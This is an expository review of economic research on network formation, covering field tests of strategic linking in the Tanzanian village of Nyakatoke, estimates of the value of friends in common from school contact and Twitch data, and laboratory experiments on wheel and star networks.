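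### A test in a Tanzanian village

*An optimal test for strategic interaction in social and economic network formation* (Pelican and Graham, 2020) tests only whether γ is positive. The data come from Nyakatoke, a Tanzanian village where the economist De Weerdt asked adults in all 119 households whom they could rely on for help. Pelican and Graham treat each answer as a one-sided link from the household that gave it.

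Pelican and Graham start with a model without strategic interaction. Households can differ in how many links they send and receive, and three wealth levels and three religions divide them into nine groups with their own preferences for one another. The model has 319 parameters, 238 for the households and 81 for the groups, and its noise follows a logistic distribution. If the model is correct, all networks with the same number of links to and from each household, and the same number between each pair of groups, are equally likely. They can therefore test the model without estimating how sociable each household is.

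Researchers can generate networks to compare with the real one by rewiring it. Suppose household 1 links to household 2, and household 3 links to household 4. If 1 links to 4 and 3 links to 2 instead, every household still sends and receives as many links as before. If 2 and 4 belong to the same group, the number of links between groups also stays the same. Most rewirings would change that number, so the procedure combines several whose effects on it cancel out.

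Pelican and Graham test the alternative that households want to be go-betweens. In this alternative, a household benefits from connecting two others that have no direct link, and it shares the benefit equally with any other household that connects the same two. Pelican and Graham derive the statistic best suited to detecting a weak preference of this kind. Its value is far higher in the real network than in the rewired networks, so they reject the model without strategic interaction.

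Another, simpler measure is the gap between the 90th and 50th percentiles of betweenness, which describes how often a household lies on shortest paths between others. This gap is larger in Nyakatoke than in random graphs with the same number of links, even when the simulated networks also keep each household's number of links, or both that and the links between groups. But each added restriction brings the simulated gap closer to the real one, so sociability and, to a lesser extent, similarity explain part of the inequality. Comparing Nyakatoke only with G(n, p) would have exaggerated the role of strategy.

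The test would handle the sociable and shy agents correctly, because the rewired networks keep everyone's number of links. It would also handle the two-group example if researchers knew the groups. If they did not, the rewired networks would have clustering of about 0.1 instead of 0.2, and a test based on clustering would reject the model without interaction even though no agent cares about other links. Pelican and Graham therefore treat a rejection as evidence for a particular form of strategic interaction only if either that form or the model without interaction is true.

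The test can also miss real effects. If households prefer partners whom many others name, the test cannot detect this, because the rewired networks keep the number of times each household is named. The test also gives only the sign of γ, not its size. Pelican and Graham suggest that a positive γ may be enough to justify subsidising links, but this would not follow if households benefit from being go-betweens. A household that becomes the second go-between for a pair takes half of the first one's benefit and adds nothing to the total.

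### How much a partner's friends are worth

A chapter of Dekel's *Essays on Network Formation and Farsighted Behavior* (2023), written with Comola, estimates the size of an externality in the same village. It treats links as agreements between two households to help each other, and records one whenever either household named the other. This gives 490 links among 7,021 pairs of households, or an average of 8.2 per household.

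Theory does not clearly predict whether having many other partners makes someone a more valuable partner. Such a person may be better able to help after a bad harvest, much as a well-connected friend passes on more news in the connections model. But they may also have less to spare for each partner, as in the co-author model.

Dekel and Comola assume that households do not know one another's private reasons for linking and so act on what they expect the network to look like. They also assume that pairs with the same traits are equally likely to be linked and that households' expectations are correct. They first estimate those expectations from the share of similar pairs that are linked, then estimate how the expected number of a potential partner's friends affects the probability of proposing a link to that partner.

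Each additional friend raises this probability by about 0.016, or 9 percent of its average. Three additional friends have about the same effect as sharing a religion, which raises it by 0.050, while a family tie raises it by 0.293. The wealth of a partner's friends appears to matter when it is included on its own, but the effect disappears once the number of friends is included too.

These estimates favour the positive externality, but they depend on how the method separates a partner's friends from the partner's own qualities. The method predicts the number of friends from traits such as family, religion and location. If villagers value a household's many relatives or central location for their own sake, the estimated value of the household's friends will wrongly include part of that appeal. The method also assumes that the value of a link does not depend on the agent's own other links,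 which rules out any effect of friends in common. It leaves out unobserved differences in sociability, and the data leave out partners outside the village, who made up 34 percent of those named.

The two Nyakatoke studies use the same survey, so they are not independent evidence. One suggests that households want to be go-betweens, which would make them compete with one another, while the other suggests that they want well-connected partners, who benefit everyone linked to them. The evidence that links in Nyakatoke depend on other links is therefore stronger than the evidence about who gains from them.

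### Friends in common at school and on Twitch

Gao and Li (September 2026) estimate the effect of friends in common from a single network, without assuming how agents choose among stable networks. For any candidate values of β and γ, researchers can calculate the part of a link's value that does not depend on noise, which Gao and Li call the index. If a pair is linked, its noise must be no higher than its index, so if the index is at most some number c, the noise is also at most c. Unlinked pairs give a limit in the other direction.

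Suppose that, for some candidate values of β and γ, 60 percent of a large set of pairs are linked and have an index of at most zero. The noise must then be at most zero for at least 60 percent of these pairs. Under a standard logistic distribution, the expected share is only 50 percent, so Gao and Li reject the candidate values if chance cannot explain the difference. This reasoning holds in any stable network because it requires only that existing links are worth having and missing ones are not. In 500 simulated networks of each size they tried, the range of values not rejected always included the true ones. It was narrow enough to establish the sign of γ in 75 percent of networks with 100 agents and in all of those with 400 or more.

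The first application concerns 327 students in nine classes at a high school, who wore sensors that recorded face-to-face contact for a week. Two students count as linked if the sensors recorded at least two 20-second intervals of contact between them. The other six networks are friendships among Twitch streamers, one network for each language. The following table gives the 95 percent ranges for the effect on the index of one more friend in common.

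| Network | Agents | Links | Effect of one more friend in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school contacts | 327 | 4,031 | 0.045 to 0.370 |
| Twitch, German | 9,498 | 153,138 | 0.350 to 2.250 |
| Twitch, English | 7,126 | 35,324 | 0.650 to 8.475 |
| Twitch, Spanish | 4,648 | 59,382 | 0.325 to 2.850 |
| Twitch, French | 6,549 | 112,666 | 0.225 to 1.825 |
| Twitch, Portuguese | 1,912 | 31,299 | 0.100 to 1.000 |
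| Twitch, Russian | 4,385 | 37,304 | 0.400 to 4.100 |

All seven ranges are above zero. At the school, one more contact in common would raise a pair's 10 percent chance of a link to between 10.4 and 13.9 percent before anyone else reacted. The Twitch estimates apply only up to a capped number of friends in common, because a few pairs have very many, up to 1,432 in the German network. In the English network the cap is one, so the estimate compares pairs that have a friend in common with pairs that have none.

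In the connections model, a friend in common makes a direct link less valuable, so the sign would be negative. If these estimates are right, some other benefit, such as trust or the ease of meeting as a group, must outweigh this effect.

The results also have explanations that involve no benefit from having friends in common. At the school, the model accounts for students' traits only through whether two students are in the same class and whether their classes are of the same type. Without an effect of friends in common, the model allows only three link probabilities for the 45 combinations of classes. If some classes were livelier than others, that could be enough to reject this version. The sensors may also record three students talking together as three linked pairs, which produces triangles even if no contact encourages another. On Twitch, people may meet through mutual friends, as in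 Jackson and Rogers's random process, whether or not they value having friends in common.

Unobserved sociability is another possible explanation, since Gao and Li's model has no terms a_i and a_j to capture it. They control for each Twitch streamer's view count and mature content, but two streamers with the same view count can differ greatly in how many friends they make.

Gao, Li and Xu address this problem in a companion paper of March 2026, which builds on a method of Graham's. They take four agents and compare the links 12 and 34 with the links 13 and 24. Each agent appears once on each side, so the sociability terms cancel:

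(a₁ + a₂) + (a₃ + a₄) − (a₁ + a₃) − (a₂ + a₄) = 0

The remainder depends on traits, noise and the agents' positions in the network. Combining this comparison with limits like those above gives a range for γ that sociability cannot distort. So far, Gao, Li and Xu have tried the method only on simulated networks, where it can produce informative ranges. Applying it to the Twitch data would show whether friends in common still matter after removing differences in popularity.

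## What people do in link-formation experiments

In laboratory experiments, subjects earn money according to a payoff formula that the experimenter chooses. The experimenter therefore knows the value and externality of every link and can work out the predicted networks in advance, whereas researchers using field data have to infer what a link is worth from the links that people form. Most experiments use Bala and Goyal's one-sided games, where the only strict equilibria are a wheel, a star or no links at all.

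### Wheels in groups of six

*Principles of Network Development and Evolution* (Callander and Plott, 2002) reports on twelve sessions at the California Institute of Technology, each with six subjects and 10 to 20 rounds. Every subject held a piece of information worth 20 or 25 cents to anyone who received it. Links were one-way and cost 15 cents each. Only the 120 wheels, out of more than a billion possible networks, are strict equilibria.

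Callander and Plott counted a group as settled once it had formed the same network three rounds in a row. Eight of the twelve groups settled, seven of them on a wheel and one on a wasteful equilibrium. In six of the seven wheels, subjects linked to the next person in seating order, so they apparently used the seating to coordinate. Seeing what others were doing also helped. Six of seven groups settled when subjects could watch and revise links during a two-minute round, compared with two of five when subjects chose simultaneously.

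In three of the settled groups, the experimenters then doubled the price of links between neighbours to 30 cents. The old wheel was still an equilibrium, because anyone who switched alone to a cheaper link would have saved 15 cents but lost at least 25 cents' worth of information. All three groups nevertheless moved to a new wheel without links between neighbours, in which everyone earned 15 cents more per round than they would have in the old wheel at the new price.

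### The missing star

Falk and Kosfeld (2003), in *It's all about connections*, compared one-way and two-way flow in groups of four. Their subjects were 160 students in Zurich, who played 15 rounds each and changed groups after every five. Each person a subject could reach was worth 10 points, and a link cost 5, 15 or 25. Each treatment produced 120 networks.

| Flow and link cost | Predicted (strict equilibrium) | Strict equilibria | All Nash equilibria | Still in equilibrium a round later |
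|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, 5 | Wheel | 41% | 48% | 93% |
| One-way, 15 | Wheel or empty | 52% | 52% | 82% |
| One-way, 25 | Wheel or empty | 59% | 59% | 100% |
| Two-way, 5 | Centre-sponsored star | 0% | 31% | 42% |
| Two-way, 15 | Empty | 0% | 9% | 11% |

With one-way flow, the wheel appeared in 41 to 52 percent of rounds, compared with the 7 percent expected if each subject had linked to one other at random. With practice, the share of equilibria rose from 13 percent in the first round to 83 percent in the last. With two-way flow, no group formed the predicted network.

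One explanation is that a star is harder to coordinate on than a wheel, because somebody has to be the centre, while in a wheel everyone does the same thing. In every treatment, subjects formed exactly one link in at least 73 percent of their decisions, as everyone must in a wheel. In a centre-sponsored star, the centre forms all the links and the others form none.

Falk and Kosfeld think this cannot be the full explanation, because groups with two-way flow usually abandoned an equilibrium after reaching it, when they had already solved the coordination problem. They put more weight on subjects' dislike of unequal payoffs. In a centre-sponsored star where each link costs 5 points, the centre earns 25 points and the others earn 40 each, whereas everyone earns the same in a wheel. They also find that subjects were more likely to change their links after a round with unequal payoffs, even after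 controlling for whether those links had been a best response.

The evidence that inequality drives subjects away from two-way equilibria is weaker than it looks. When these equilibria aren't strict, subjects can often switch partners without lowering their payoffs, so a group may leave the equilibrium even if no one minds the inequality. This can't happen in a wheel, which is a strict equilibrium, because a subject who switched would earn less.

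Falk and Kosfeld also attribute the fall from 31 to 9 percent at the higher link cost to inequality. A simpler explanation is that fewer of the efficient networks are equilibria at that cost. At both costs, about a third of groups formed an efficient network, which connects all four members with three links. There are 128 such networks if we distinguish them by who pays for each link. All of them are equilibria at a cost of 5, but only 28 are at a cost of 15, because nobody gains by paying 15 for a link that leads to a single person. If groups had formed the 128 networks equally often, 7 percent of all networks formed at the higher cost would have been equilibria, close to the 9 percent observed.

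### Giving the star a natural centre

*In search of stars* (Goeree, Riedl and Ule, 2005) examines whether stars form when agents differ. Groups of six played for 30 rounds with two-way flow and decay. A link cost 24 points, and an ordinary subject's information was worth 16 points at a distance of one and 12 at a distance of two. For identical agents, the equilibria are the empty network and any star in which the outer agents pay for the links. Such a star gives the centre 80 points and the others 40 each.

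Some groups had a member whose links cost only 7 points, some had a member whose information was worth twice as much, and some had one of each. The table shows how often any kind of star appeared in the last five rounds.

| Special members | Everyone knows who they are | Identity hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | – |
| One with cheap links | 17% | 27% |
| One with valuable information | 75% | 83% |
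| One of each | 95% | 60% |

Each percentage comes from only four to seven groups, but the effect of valuable information is large. Stars took time to develop even when information was valuable, and they were rare in the first five rounds of every treatment.

A member with valuable information is an obvious centre, which makes coordination easier. The star around that member is also less unequal, with 80 points for the centre and 56 for each of the others, so this treatment alone cannot separate the two explanations. The groups with a cheap-link member are more informative, because stars were rare there despite similar advantages. If that member pays for all the links, the centre gets 45 points and the others get 64 each, so the gap is even smaller. The centre is also just as easy to identify when everyone knows who has the cheap links.

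Goeree and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in who can withdraw a link. A centre who drops a link loses 16 points but saves 7, for an initial net loss of 9. The outer agent loses 64 points but can get them back by paying 24 for a new link, which gives the centre the same connection for free. When the outer agents pay for the links, the centre has none to withdraw.

When both special members were present and known, 19 of the 20 final networks were stars around the member with valuable information. These stars have a total payoff of 377 points, compared with 429 for a star in which the cheap-link member pays for every link. In the second star, the four ordinary members would each earn 20 points more, but the cheap-link member would earn 12 less and the member with valuable information 16 less.

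### Groups of fifty

Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on Group Size Effects in Network Formation Games*, tested one-way and two-way flow in groups of 10 and 50. Each group played five paid rounds of six minutes. Subjects could add and delete links at any moment, and their payoff for the round was the one they had at a randomly chosen moment after the first minute. Another person's information was worth up to 10 points, and a link cost 20 points in the small groups and 100 in the large ones. The efficient network for one-way flow was the wheel. For two-way flow it was the star, because information decayed slightly. The results are from the last 30 seconds of each round.

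| Flow and group size | Share of the highest possible total payoff | Share of subjects in the largest component | Subjects playing a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, 10 | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| One-way, 50 | 37% | 52% | 80% |
| Two-way, 10 | 88% | 92% | 68% |
| Two-way, 50 | 81% | 96% | 54% |

The large one-way groups did by far the worst, although their members played best responses more often than subjects in either two-way treatment. The damage a mistake does to other people seems to matter more than how often people make one. One missing link in a wheel halves the total information its members receive. If each subject had a 2 percent chance of leaving out their link, a wheel of 10 would be broken 18 percent of the time and a wheel of 50 would be broken 64 percent. In a star whose outer members pay for the links, a missing link cuts off only one person.

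Choi and colleagues estimate that subjects in the large one-way groups also made about 20 percent of their decisions by following a mistaken rule, linking to the person with the most links. That person need not be well informed when information flows only one way. The estimated share was close to zero in the other three treatments.

The small two-way groups came close to a star even though all members were alike and the centre of a complete star would earn 91 points and every other member 64. Unequal payoffs therefore don't rule out stars. But subjects saw only their own payoffs, which may have made the inequality easier to accept. They could also respond to each other continuously, as in Callander and Plott's more successful sessions, whereas Falk and Kosfeld's subjects had five rounds of simultaneous choices before their group broke up.

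### Mutual consent and payments to go-betweens

Carrillo and Gaduh, in *The Strategic Formation of Networks*, tested pairwise stability directly in groups of six, where a link required the consent of both people. Groups tended to converge to a pairwise stable network when one existed, and not to converge when none did. When there were several, subjects tended to coordinate on one with high payoffs. These results support the theory, which correctly predicted both where groups would settle and when they would fail to settle.

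In *Brokerage*, Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2022) varied only the rule for paying go-betweens. If agents earn commissions only when they are indispensable, theory predicts connected circles with moderate inequality. If agents earn commissions by being on the shortest paths between others, it predicts a few hubs with far more links and income than everyone else. Subjects' networks followed the theory under both rules. General habits of linking can't easily explain this difference, because they should have produced similar networks under both rules.

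### How far ahead people look

Most choices in these experiments fit short-sighted self-interest. Carrillo and Gaduh report a generally high share of choices that were best for the subject when looking only one step ahead. Subjects made other choices more often when they could undo them or had little to lose.

Some subjects seem to accept a loss now to get a better network later. In Callander and Plott's five sessions with simultaneous choices, best responses explain individual behaviour poorly. Five of the 30 subjects formed, in every round, the link they would have in a wheel that follows the seating order, including two in sessions where no wheel ever appeared. Callander and Plott interpret this as an attempt to teach the others. In the two sessions that settled, about three subjects per round followed the wheel's more popular direction beforehand, compared with 1.3 to 2.7 in the other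 three sessions. Five sessions are too few to show that teaching made the difference, and the five subjects may simply have picked an obvious pattern and stuck to it.

In the two-way groups of 50, a few subjects bought many links early in the round, apparently to attract links from others, and then gradually deleted their own. One of them usually became the hub, but competition left the best-connected subjects with an average of about −60 points over the paid part of the round, when someone with no links would have earned 10. In a related game where subjects also chose how much effort to contribute, Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2019), in *Network Formation in Large Groups*, found that would-be hubs competed less fiercely when everyone's payoffs were visible.

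In *Limited Farsightedness in Network Formation* (2016), Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues designed a game to test short-sighted against fully farsighted stability. They found evidence against both, and estimated that subjects looked about two steps ahead. Which stable network a group reached depended on how much foresight was needed to sustain it, not on its efficiency. Carrillo and Gaduh's groups, by contrast, favoured networks with high payoffs. Foresight would explain both results if the high-payoff networks in Carrillo and Gaduh's game were also easier to sustain.

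### Do people consider third parties?

Goeree and colleagues looked for signs of concern for others in their subjects' decisions to keep or change links. Ordinary subjects were more likely to keep their links after a round in which the group had earned a lot. In most treatments, they were more likely to change their links after earning less than others. But a group earns a lot when its network works well, and then selfish subjects also have reason to keep their links. After each round, subjects saw the network and their own payoff, so anyone who cared about the others' payoffs had to work them out.

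Falk and Kosfeld's data contain a more direct sign of generosity. With two-way flow and a link cost of 15, about a quarter of all networks were efficient but not in equilibrium. In each, one subject paid 15 points for a link that reached only one person and was worth 10. Cutting it would have gained that subject 5 points and cost the other three a total of 50. Some subjects may have paid for such links on purpose. But everyone chose at the same time, so others may have hoped to reach more people. The low share of equilibria that survived to the next round also suggests that many of these networks were accidents.

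People can also miss links that would benefit themselves. In *Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games* (Horváth, 2025), subjects chose both their partners and an effort level, and each person's effort made their partners' effort more productive. Subjects put in more effort than self-interest required but formed too few links, so they earned less than in equilibrium. They linked to the hardest workers and ignored others, even when linking to one of them would have been profitable. Ignoring externalities cannot explain those missing links, and subjects did not form significantly more links when links cost less.

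Alapini, Djima and Zhazhin (2026), in *A comment on "Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games"*, repeated the analysis and reproduced every reported effect. Effort was 38 to 97 percent above the equilibrium level. The complete network appeared in about 25 percent of final rounds in groups of five and almost never in groups of nine. The extra effort helped partners, but subjects may also have misjudged how much effort was best for themselves.

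None of these experiments keeps the two partners' gains from a link fixed while changing only its effect on outsiders, which would be a cleaner test. They also mostly study links that help others, so the prediction that people form too many harmful links remains largely untested.

Money payoffs make the predictions exact, but they leave out much of what people get from a relationship, such as enjoyment, loyalty or a sense of obligation. Subjects also usually saw the whole network, could not talk, and had no way to compensate one another. Outside the laboratory, people have found ways to make an expensive central position acceptable. Falk and Kosfeld describe the Maring of New Guinea, where one clan gives a large and expensive feast for its neighbours, who must then host their own in later years. Each feast is a star network in which the clan at the centre pays, and the clans take turns hosting.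 In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, a group of four had only five rounds together, barely enough for everyone to take one turn at the centre.
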